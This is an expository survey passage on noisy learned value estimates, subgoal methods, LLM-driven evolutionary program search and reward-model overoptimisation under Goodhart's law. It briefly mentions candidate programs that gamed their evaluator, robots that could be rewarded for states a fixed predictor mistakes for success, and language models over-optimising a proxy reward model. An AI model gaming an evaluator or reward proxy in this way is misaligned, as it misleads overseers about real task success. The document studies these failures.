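If the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal and the discount factor is 0.99, a state d steps from the goal has a value of 0.99^d. Suppose an agent on a line of cells compares the estimated values of the two neighboring cells and moves to the one with the higher estimate. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.001.

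| Steps to the goal | True value | Gain from one step nearer | Chance of going the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.0091 | practically 0 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.0037 | practically 0 |
| 200 | 0.134 | 0.0014 | 3% |
| 300 | 0.049 | 0.0005 | 24% |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.00007 | 46% |

Ten steps from the goal, the gain in value from moving one step nearer is nine times the typical error in the estimate. At 500 steps, the error is 15 times the gain, so the agent does little better than chance. The true values rise with each step toward the goal, so the true objective has no local optima or plateaus, but the estimates have many.

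Changing the discount factor does not solve this. At 0.999, the gain at 500 steps rises to 0.0006, still below the error, while the gain at 10 steps falls from 0.0091 to 0.0010.

Without discounting, each step changes the value by 1 at any distance. But errors tend to grow with distance, because a network whose estimates are off by 10% will be off by 1 step at 10 steps from the goal and by 50 at 500. *HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument with a similar one-dimensional example. It also explains why a good move gains so little relative to the total distance. A wrong move far from the goal usually adds only a step or two, because the agent can correct it immediately, so good and bad moves have nearly equal values.

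In their model, the typical error is a fraction σ of the true distance. At distance T, the agent compares cells at distances T − 1 and T + 1, whose values differ by 2. The errors of the two estimates combine to a typical size of σ√(2T² + 2), so the chance of a wrong move is

Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1))),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With 10% errors, the chance is 8% at 10 steps and 44% at 100.

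### Choosing a subgoal first

HIQL addresses this problem by splitting the decision in two. The agent first chooses a *subgoal*, the state k steps away that it estimates is closest to the goal. It then chooses the move that it estimates will bring it closer to the subgoal. The first choice compares states that are far apart, so the difference in their values is large. The second uses only short distances, where the errors are small.

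Suppose the goal is 100 steps away, the distance estimates have errors of 10% and the subgoals are 10 steps away. The agent chooses between subgoals that are 90 and 110 steps from the goal. These distances differ by 20, compared with 2 when the agent chooses a single step directly, and it picks the wrong subgoal with probability 8%. Moving towards the subgoal also goes wrong with probability 8%, so the total chance of a wrong move is at most 16%, compared with 44% for a direct choice with the same distance estimates. With subgoals 2 or 50 steps away, the bound rises to 39%, because one of the two choices is almost as hard as the direct one.

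HIQL learns everything from recordings. After learning a value function, it trains one network to propose subgoals by imitating the states that came k steps later in the recordings, with more weight on those that the value function rates as closer to the goal. A second network imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on those that brought the robot closer to the subgoal. In maze tests with a simulated four-legged robot, the average success rates over eight runs were:

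| Maze | No subgoals | Next state as subgoal | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 64% | 75% | 87% |
| Large | 51% | 49% | 88% |
| Ultra | 22% | 30% | 53% |

The method in the middle column serves as a control because it also makes two decisions but looks only one step ahead. It did no better than the direct method in the large maze, which suggests that the spacing of the subgoals matters and not just the extra network. Some of the benefit of subgoals is unrelated to noisy values. Plain imitation, which uses no value function, succeeded in 20% of attempts in the large maze without subgoals and 64% with them.

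In a more direct test, which used picture-based mazes, the learned values became noisier as the goal got further away. In mazes absent from the training data, 60% of HIQL's actions were correct for goals at least 50 steps away, compared with 48% for a policy without subgoals. Over all distances, the figures were 68% and 60%.

The theory assumes that errors in neighbouring states are independent. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false for a smooth neural network. If the network overestimated both neighbours by the same amount, the error would cancel in the comparison, and the direct choice would be safer than the formula implies.

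### More data or a shorter horizon

Larger datasets should make the estimates more accurate, so enough data might solve the problem. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this on four simulated tasks, with up to a billion recorded moves for each, about a thousand times the usual amount. In one task, a robot arm had to pick up and place several cubes. In two others, it had to press buttons to solve Lights Out, a puzzle in which each button also switches its neighbours. In the fourth, a humanoid robot had to find its way through a giant maze.

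They made the tasks easier in other respects, giving the programs exact positions instead of camera images and leaving out goals unlike those in the data. They also checked that the same kind of data was enough to solve versions with fewer objects. None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, even with a billion moves, and all four failed completely on the cubes. Success rates often stopped rising well below 100%. Making the networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but did not solve them.

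Park and colleagues attribute the difficulty of far goals to two effects of a long *horizon*, the number of steps to the goal. First, the best action becomes a complicated function of the current state and a distant goal. Second, each state's estimate is learned from the next state's estimate, so it inherits any error there and may add its own, and the errors build up over the whole route.

They isolated the second effect with a simulated combination lock. At each position, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared Q-learning that updates each estimate from the next position with a version that updates it from the position 64 steps later. On a lock with 4,096 positions, the 64-step version shortens the chain of updates from 4,096 links to 64. Both versions matched their immediate training targets about equally well, but the one-step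 version had much larger errors in its values, which grew with distance from the end. Its success also fell faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks and slower learning helped little, if at all.

The same remedy helped on the robot tasks. Looking several steps ahead in each update improved results on many of them, and using subgoals improved results on others. The paper's own method, SHARSA, does both. It proposes several subgoals that resemble later states in the data, chooses the one with the highest estimated value, and imitates recorded actions to reach it. Only SHARSA and a variant of it made real progress on all four tasks, and no method mastered all of them.

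This is strong evidence that more data alone does not solve the problem for these methods at this scale. It is weaker evidence about planning with a learned model of the world, which Park and colleagues left for later work.

Shortening the horizon can also discard information the agent needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in some cases no algorithm, however sophisticated, can make it safe. Suppose a robot has to pick up a key and open a door 200 steps later, but its program learns from separate 50-step segments. No segment contains both events, so picking up the key appears to have no benefit. A program that chooses subgoals by their distance from the final goal could still recognise the key's value, but one that judges each segment on its own could not. The paper presents this as a complement to the 2025 results, and the two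 are compatible because a method can help on most tasks and still fail on some.

### Puzzles and proofs

Noisy estimates waste effort even when a program can try alternatives. In *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?*, Zawalski, Góral and colleagues (2024) added random errors to learned distances and measured the effect on search programs. Best-first search solved nearly every problem with the original estimates, but its success rate fell as the errors grew, in some cases to zero. AdaSubS, a method that searches over subgoals at several distances, was almost unaffected. The researchers counted every state a program visited, including those between subgoals.

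Their analysis of a simplified search shows why. At each step, the program considers three candidates, each equally likely to lie anywhere from k moves closer to the goal to k moves further away, and takes the one it estimates is closest. If the estimates can be wrong by up to 20 moves, a search with k = 1 gets 0.025 moves closer per step on average. With k = 8, it gets 1.4 moves closer, or 0.175 for each of the eight moves in a subgoal, seven times as much as with k = 1.

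Subgoal search did much better than ordinary search when the Rubik's Cube solutions used for training came from four different solvers, but the gap disappeared when they came from one. Any scrambled cube is at most 20 moves from the solution, but a beginner's method often takes over 200. A network trained on a mixture of solvers is therefore given very different distances for similar positions, and its estimates are inconsistent.

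Zawalski and colleagues also found that subgoals clearly helped in proving inequalities, where each move is a proof step. Predicting the number of remaining steps suits theorem proving because it is hard to tell from a partial proof how much is left, while a program can check a finished proof with certainty. LeanProgress, from 2025, trains a language model to predict how many steps remain in proofs written for the proof checker Lean, and uses the prediction to choose which partial proof to extend. Its developers reported a modest increase in the number of theorems proved.

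Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses reinforcement learning to estimate a similar quantity. It loses one point for each proof step, so the value of a partial proof is minus the expected number of steps left. When a step splits the problem into several parts, AlphaProof must prove all of them, and it uses the value of the hardest part as the value of the whole. Chess programs do something similar when they assume the opponent will choose the longest defence.

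### Steps to go as a reward for robots

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, used predicted steps to go to let robots practise without a hand-written reward. They started with a model already trained on images and text from the web. They then trained it on recordings of people operating robots, both to imitate the actions and to predict the steps remaining until a given goal. During practice, a robot's reward for each action was the drop in the prediction:

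reward = d(before) − d(after).

If the prediction falls from 60 steps to 55, the robot gets a reward of 5. If it then drops the object and the prediction rises to 90, it loses 35. Unlike the bicycle's bonus, this reward also penalizes moving away. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9, five steps straight to the goal give a total discounted reward of 4.1, while stepping back and forth forever gives 0.5.

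The robot uses the same prediction to decide when to stop, counting an attempt as successful once the predicted number of steps falls below a small threshold. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this more reliable than training the model to detect success directly. This makes sense if long-range predictions are the least accurate, because the test depends only on the last few steps.

| Task | Success before practice | Success after | Amount of practice |
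|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing blocks, real robots | 62–63% | 87–88% | about 20 hours on three or four robots |
| Pushing a banana, real robots | 63% | 85% | about 8 hours on two robots |
| Pushing blocks in a simulator, after training on real robots | 22% | 59% | 3% more attempts |

In the first task, one person could supervise all the robots. Quadrupling the number of human demonstrations barely changed the success rate before practice, but adding a few per cent more attempts, made by the robots themselves, raised the success rate by 25 percentage points.

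These gains show that the predicted distance was good enough for the agent to outperform the people whose demonstrations it learned from. In a simple navigation test, the demonstrations deliberately passed through five unnecessary waypoints. The imitating agent copied the detours, but after practice it took nearly direct routes. The predictions included the time for the detours, but states closer to the goal still usually had fewer steps left, so the reward generally favored moving toward the goal.

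*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, 2025) applied the idea to longer household and factory jobs. The team trained a value function to predict minus the number of steps until success, with a large penalty for failed attempts. Because jobs vary greatly in length, they divided the prediction by the length of the longest attempt at the same job, so it always lies between −1 and 0.

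The system uses this prediction to label recorded actions as better or worse, not as a reward during practice. If, over two seconds, the predicted time to completion falls from 60 seconds to 55, it has fallen three seconds more than the time elapsed, so those actions were better than expected. If it falls only to 59, the robot has lost a second. The policy trains on all the recordings and their labels, and the developers then have it produce actions of the kind labeled better. Judging progress over several steps at a time is also less sensitive to noise than judging each of the 50 motor commands sent every second.

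On folding varied laundry and making espresso, the full training procedure more than doubled successful jobs per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. But the procedure included new demonstrations and human corrections, and the developers marked every correction as better regardless of the value function's estimate. The results therefore support the procedure as a whole, and the learned distance may account for only part of the gain.

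### Where the predictions fail

A predictor trained only on successful attempts has no examples of dead ends. In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck there. The true distance to the goal is then infinite, but the predictor may estimate that the puzzle is nearly solved. Zawalski and colleagues found that 18.5% of the states best-first search visited were dead ends. With subgoals eight steps away, the share fell to 10%, probably because the search relied less on the predicted distance and more on imitating moves that had led to solutions. The π∗0.6 value function partly avoids this problem because it is also trained on failed attempts.

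Unfamiliar surroundings also cause errors. Veerapaneni and colleagues trained a car-navigation heuristic to estimate only the extra cost of leaving a small window. When they enlarged the window, their network became less accurate on maps it had not seen in training. A small patch of obstacles on a new map probably resembles some patch on an old one, but a whole map is much less likely to have a close match. This makes near goals easier to learn, independently of noise or discounting.

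Subgoals can fail in the same way. The method with eight-step subgoals beat ordinary search on familiar Sokoban boards, but its performance dropped sharply on unfamiliar layouts, where the states it proposed were less likely to be reachable. Ordinary search is safer here because it chooses from legal moves.

The banana task shows that a predictor can work on unfamiliar objects. The training recordings contained only blocks, yet the predicted number of steps remaining was accurate enough for the robot to learn to push the banana from the middle or the tips so that it would not spin. Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute this to the predictor's earlier training on images and text. In their simulated block task, predictors without that training gave erratic results and hardly any improvement when there were few demonstrations.

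More training can't make a learned distance accurate if the observations don't show how close the goal is. In a simulated task of pushing a peg into a socket, none of the four cameras showed whether the peg had reached the end, so Ghasemipour and colleagues had to add a small reward from the simulator for success. Chance causes a different error in HIQL, which learns its values from sequences of states without the actions. If a robot reached its goal through a lucky bounce, the recorded states look the same as if it had chosen the bounce, so HIQL assigns values as though the robot could repeat it.

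Ghasemipour and colleagues keep the predictor fixed while the policy changes, so practice may lead the robot into positions that no demonstrator produced. If the predictor mistakes one of these positions for a finished job, the robot earns a reward for going there, and the attempt ends and counts as a success. Learned reward models have the same weakness.

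## Language models searching by score

A learned distance is a prediction, so it can wrongly indicate that a job is finished. When the goal is a good program, a computer can instead run each candidate and measure how well it works. Several recent systems use these measurements to guide a language model that writes the candidates.

The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Its user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program, which *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes as typically naive, and an *evaluator*, which is code that scores candidates. The system then repeats a loop, which *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out roughly as follows:

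1. The system takes programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
2. A language model writes a modified program.
3. The system compiles the new program, and the evaluator scores it.
4. If the program is correct and ranks near the top, it goes into the database.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations. AlphaEvolve can also keep separate populations, or use MAP-Elites to preserve different kinds of program. In *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), Lange, Imajuku and Cetin describe a similar system, built at Sakana AI, that adapts its choice of language model during the search.

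A language model makes different moves from the searches in the earlier examples. It can replace a whole algorithm in one step, so in principle every program is a neighbour of every other and there are no strict local optima. In practice the model makes some changes so rarely that a search can still get stuck, as one did in the 20-bit trap even though it could have escaped by flipping all 20 bits at once.

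### A score with no known maximum

A score of 17 correct bits out of 20 shows that three flips remain, but most evaluators don't measure the distance left to the goal. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on the problem of packing circles into a square. The best results scored 2.6234, 2.6358 and 2.6360. These scores rank the packings, but they don't show how much better a packing could be. When such a score stops rising, it doesn't show whether the search has found the best solution or is stuck.

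Designing the score can also take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

The method has nevertheless produced many record results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. The system also beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, on six of nine problems at equal budgets.

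### Diagnosing a stuck search

Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, looked for searches that had stopped improving even though better solutions existed. They used three kinds of task:

- **GPU kernels** are small programs that carry out one part of a language model's computation on a graphics chip. The score is speed, and each run had 200 attempts.
- **Molecules** get a score from 0 to 5 for five properties wanted in a drug, including ease of synthesis. Each run had 5,000 evaluations.
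- **Sentinel nodes** are a few members of a network whose average state should track the average of the whole network. One task was to choose 4 of 62 dolphins, and the other was to choose 5 of 217 nodes in a residence-hall network.

Most runs used ExLLM, an evolutionary system that also keeps a written summary of what has worked. Ran and colleagues tested it with four main language models and compared it with three other systems.

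They call a design idea shared by a family of candidates a *principle*, and they diagnose "principle-level search collapse" from three conditions:

| Condition | GPU kernels | Molecules | Residence hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to a reference | at least twice the expert's running time | best score below 4.3, against a reference of 4.699 | at least twice the reference error |
| Narrowing | at most 2 effective designs among the 10 fastest | at most 3 effective scaffolds among the top 50 | at most 31.9 effective nodes in the top 50 sets |
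| Plateau, with at least 30% of the budget left | later gains close at most 10% of the remaining gap | later gains total at most 0.01 | error falls by at most 1% |

A scaffold is the core structure of a molecule. The effective number is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each design's share of the top candidates. It is 2 for two designs with equal shares, but only 1.1 if one of them accounts for 49 of 50 candidates.

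A run shows strong support for collapse if it meets all three conditions. Limited support usually means a gap together with either narrowing or a plateau. Of the 161 runs that Ran and colleagues could assess, 78.3% showed some support, including 55.3% with strong support:

| Task | Runs | Strong | Limited | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels | 96 | 53 | 18 | 25 |
| Molecules | 40 | 23 | 13 | 4 |
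| Residence hall | 25 | 13 | 6 | 6 |

These totals leave out two control tasks on which narrowing did no harm. The dolphin network has only 557,845 possible choices, so the best one is known, and ExLLM's average errors were within 5% of it. In the other control, a simple kernel called RMSNorm, all 25 runs took less than half the expert's time, although 24 had narrowed to at most two effective designs.

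### Many kernels, one design

The kernels show how a search can produce varied programs that repeat one idea. To generate each new word, a language model compares it with stored data for all the earlier words. One kernel design pads the stored data for several texts to the same length and processes everything in one large matrix multiplication. Another splits each text's data into blocks, processes the blocks in parallel and merges the partial results. A search can produce dozens of kernels that have different block sizes but all use the first design.

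By the end of the runs, the ten fastest kernels represented only 1.03 to 1.14 effective designs on average. Their code still varied a lot with three of the four language models, where pairs of these kernels shared an average of only 28 to 45% of their five-token sequences.

GPT-4o, an older model tested for comparison, showed the same pattern on molecules. About 83% of its proposals were new, compared with 12 to 34% for the four main models. But in each of its five runs, the ten best molecules all had the same scaffold.

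The written summaries in the residence-hall runs partly explain the narrowing. One summary by DeepSeek's model restricted all future candidates to eight nodes, which allows only 56 of the 3.8 billion possible sets.

New designs also tend to start badly. Ran and colleagues recorded 186 occasions on which a kernel search first tried a different design, and counted how many more kernels it then wrote using that design:

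| First kernel compared with the fastest so far | Occasions | Median number of later kernels | Never tried again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 73 | 59 | 3% |
| Up to twice as slow | 69 | 5 | 23% |
| More than twice as slow | 44 | 1 | 36% |

This is the stepping-stone problem from the walking-robot experiment. Scoring favours a carefully tuned version of a worse design over the first draft of a better one. In one run with Claude Sonnet 5, the expert's design first appeared in a kernel almost four times slower than the best so far. The search produced 63 more kernels with that design, and the fastest ran in two thirds of the time the expert's kernel took.

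The figures don't prove that low scores caused the searches to abandon designs, because a model that writes a poor first version of a design may also be bad at improving it. The pattern was the same for designs that appeared with at least 50 attempts left, so late arrival doesn't explain it.

### Thresholds and references

The number of diagnosed cases depends on the thresholds Ran and colleagues chose. For ExLLM's 82 assessable kernel runs, the default settings give 49 strong cases. Requiring only 20% of the budget to remain at the plateau gives 55, while requiring 50% gives 36. Changing the limit on effective designs makes little difference, giving 47 cases at a limit of 1.5 and 50 at 3. The narrowing is therefore a more robust finding than the length of the plateaus.

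A gap between a search's result and the reference shows that a better solution exists, but not that the search should have found it within its budget. The reference molecule was the best from 100 earlier runs of ExLLM, the system used in most of the tests, and a single run will usually fall short of that even if nothing is wrong with it. The residence-hall reference was also the best of 100 runs, and the kernel references came from expert programmers.

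Counting designs can overstate how varied a search is. PiEvo, a system that keeps an explicit list of principles, ended its molecular runs with about 31 effective scaffolds on average, but in one run, 90% of the last 1,000 attempts followed the same strategy of building molecules around large rings. PiEvo revises its principles when results differ from its predictions, so a bad idea that gives predictably bad results doesn't trigger a revision.

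### Adding variety and supplying the idea

The usual response to a plateau is to make the proposals more varied. Ran and colleagues tried this in 65 molecular runs, of which 73.8% still showed support for collapse and 53.8% showed strong support. The first row below gives the comparable ExLLM runs without added variety:

| Change | Runs | Strong | Limited | Not established | Mean best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
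| None | 20 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 4.03 |
| Some proposals made without parents | 20 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 4.05 |
| More random output | 15 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 4.09 |
| Web search | 20 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 4.11 |
| Two older language models together | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4.17 |
| Several models, one of them trained during the search | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4.29 |

Added variety helped more in comparison with this row than the overall percentages suggest. Support for collapse fell from 95% to 73.8%, and strong support fell from 80% to 53.8%. But the scores rose only slightly, and only four of the 65 runs exceeded 4.6. Even the gain from using two models is doubtful, because one of them was GPT-4o, which averaged 4.19 on its own.

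Ran and colleagues then gave the searches a hint that described the kind of solution the reference used, without revealing the solution itself. On molecules, the effect depended on the language model:

| Language model | No hint | Hint after 40% of the budget | Hint from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.00 | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.98 | 4.49 | 4.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.05 | 4.02 | 4.26 |
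| Qwen3.5 | 4.09 | 3.99 | 4.02 |

All of DeepSeek's runs with the hint reached the reference score. This partly answers the objection about references, because it shows that 5,000 evaluations were enough for this model when it had the hint. Without the hint, the score had led it to refine the wrong family of molecules, so the score was adequate for refining candidates but not for finding the right family.

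The hint did not help Qwen's model on molecules, but it halved the model's average error on the residence-hall task. On kernels, a hint given once the search had narrowed improved 13 of 41 runs and made 9 worse. A hint given from the start improved 14 of 46 runs and made 21 worse. A general warning to try a fundamentally different design did better when given from the start, improving 28 of 48 runs and making 12 worse. Models that were told the expert's design often adopted it but could not write a fast version.

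### Refining can also be the right strategy

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict these results. The researchers ran 15 language models in the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, including planning routes, packing bins and improving prompts. The best optimisers made frequent small improvements and concentrated on an ever smaller region of the search space, while weaker ones kept moving between distant regions. Novelty did not predict the final result, and it made an improvement more likely only when the search was already concentrated.

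How often a run improved on its best score explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as the model's ability to solve the task without feedback did. This is partly true by definition, because a run that keeps improving its best score will tend to end with a higher one. Better evidence comes from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which results on route planning and bin packing got steadily worse as a model that was worse at refining wrote a larger share of the proposals. The two models had similar ability without feedback, although they may have differed in other ways.

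The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compared models with each other, so a run that thoroughly refined a mediocre idea could still rank first. Ran and colleagues compared runs with an outside reference. Run length also matters, since Zhang's runs had only 300 proposals each, while the four main models in Ran's molecular runs typically plateaued after about 1,200 to 3,100 evaluations. Many of Zhang's models were also older, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Concentrating the search may therefore work well early on and become a problem only when the chosen idea can't be improved much further.

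### Evolution against fresh attempts

If the score guides the search well, evolutionary search, in which the model builds on good programs, should beat asking the model for new ones from scratch. Researchers usually compare the two methods at equal numbers of proposals. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) showed that equal counts favour evolutionary search. Its prompts include earlier programs, so each proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for a fresh attempt.

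They compared the methods again at equal token cost, after removing programs that had gamed the evaluator. The table gives the best score from evolution divided by the best score from fresh attempts, with the range over three evolutionary systems:

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | not tested |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | not tested |
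| Planning data broadcasts | 0.99–1.05 | not tested | 1.53–1.59 |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.02–1.04 | not tested | 1.15–1.25 |
| Scheduling language-model requests | 1.00 | not tested | 1.06–1.15 |

In 12 of the 15 comparisons with GPT-5 mini, evolution either led fresh attempts by 5% or less or, in one case, trailed slightly. Its clear wins were all on the Heilbronn problem, the task of placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. On that problem, editing a good arrangement kept leading to better ones. The benefit also depends on the model. Evolution's lead on broadcast planning was almost nothing with GPT-5 mini but more than 50% with Gemini.

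The comparison probably understates what evolution can do. It covered only about a fifth of the evolutionary data, because there were too few fresh attempts to match the rest, and evolution's scores were still rising. A small percentage lead can also be a real advance. In circle packing, a 4% lead is several times the difference between the best and worst of the three evolutionary systems after 40 runs each.

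*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) likewise found that simple methods rivalled elaborate ones in several domains. It attributes some apparent gains to domain knowledge built into the setup rather than to the search.

Restarts help here, as they did with the eight queens. On the Heilbronn problem, the best of 40 runs in *Evolution or Illusion?* beat the average single run by 15 to 19%, depending on the system. The best system also changed, from AdaEvolve for a single run to EvoX over 40 runs.

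### When the score is a good guide

The same score can be a good guide for one language model and a trap for another. The table gives the average running time of each model's best kernel in ExLLM, divided by the expert's time, so values below 1 beat the expert:

| Kernel | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Attention, first type, generating text | 0.76 | 1.5 | 28 | 44 |
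| Attention, second type, generating text | 1.2 | 7.1 | 22 | 74 |
| Attention, second type, reading a prompt | 3.2 | 35 | 33 | 61 |
| Mixture-of-experts layer | 10 | 30 | 38 | 46 |

All four models beat the expert on RMSNorm by improving the score. On the first attention kernel, only Sonnet did, although every model had the same evaluator and number of attempts. Sonnet also accounted for 16 of the 18 cases in which a search started with another design and found the expert's. The difference in results therefore comes partly from the moves each model is likely to make, as it did when gradient descent reached the Picbreeder skull and random mutation could not.

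A rising score is good evidence that the current design can still improve, but it is little evidence about designs the search has barely tried. In 16 of those 18 cases, the expert's design started out slower than the best kernel so far, but in nine of the 16 it eventually produced the run's fastest kernel. A search could give each new design a fixed number of attempts before comparing it with the best one so far, much as NEAT protects networks with new neurons.

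## Reward models and test scores: proxies that are wrong at the goal itself

Before Oved and colleagues could compare evolutionary search with fresh attempts, they had to remove programs that had gamed the evaluator. This problem differs from the deception in the mazes, where straight-line distance misleads only on the way to the exit, because a robot at distance zero has reached it. Many proxies, by contrast, have their highest value somewhere other than the goal.

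In the trap version of the 20-bit search, the target had the highest score, so scoring all 1,048,576 strings would have found it. Suppose instead that the score counts matching bits, but someone typed in the target with three bits wrong. Greedy search now always reaches the mistyped string, which has 17 correct bits. Restarts, larger moves and even a complete search would all end at the same string.

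The mistyped score still helps a search that starts with about ten correct bits, but it harms one that starts with 19. A search that started at the real target would move away from it.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in a paper on British monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The better-known wording, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

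- *Regressional*: the measure is the goal plus noise, so picking the highest scores also picks lucky errors. The student with the top exam mark is probably a little weaker than the mark suggests.
- *Extremal*: the highest scores lie outside the range in which anyone observed the relationship. Wind gauges may read too low in winds beyond their design limit, so a rule that predicts damage from their readings fails in the worst storms.
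- *Causal*: acting on the system changes the link between measure and goal. A company that fills a windy site with windmills slows the wind that made it choose the site.
- *Adversarial*: other people respond to the measure for their own ends. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional form of Goodhart's law unavoidable, because every inexact measure diverges from the goal among the top scores. It is also the mildest form, since the top scorers in their simple model are still better than average. In the other forms, optimizing the measure harder can make the outcome worse.

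### A reward model in place of people

Developers train many language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called the *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for people's preferences. Measuring where it goes wrong would take very many human judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the people with another model.

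Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, as the true preferences. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these labels. They optimised against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

They optimised in two ways. One was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning with PPO. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

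To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the *KL divergence* of the optimised model from the original one. It is zero for an unchanged model and grows as the model favours answers that the original would rarely have written. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score fits these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

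reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial benefit and β how quickly the proxy goes wrong. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. For best-of-n with the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in gold score |
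|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different curves, so the formulas have no theory behind them. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies did better. With reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, but β fell as the proxy grew, which makes the gold score's peak higher and moves it further out. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

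Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger model gained less because its answers were better to begin with. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result is evidence against assuming that capability alone makes over-optimisation worse.

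Regressional error cannot explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gain in gold score would be the gain in proxy score multiplied by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, half of each gain in the proxy score would be real, so the gold score would never fall as the proxy score rose. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the fall mainly to extremal error. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length where it no longer helps. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects from models as weak as theirs, and warned that the formulas might break down for stronger models.

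### What later work changed

The same pattern appears in methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length was probably not the only feature causing it.

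Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If each answer's quality is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M answers is on average at most σ√(2 log 2M) better than a typical one. Choosing among answers that appear in no comparison adds nothing, because the data contain no information about them.

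An experiment on the effect of data used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). It recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached with best-of-n sampling, up to n = 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. These fits rule out growth close to proportional to M, but they do not distinguish √log M from log M. For the two larger proxies, √log M fit better when the labels had no noise. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

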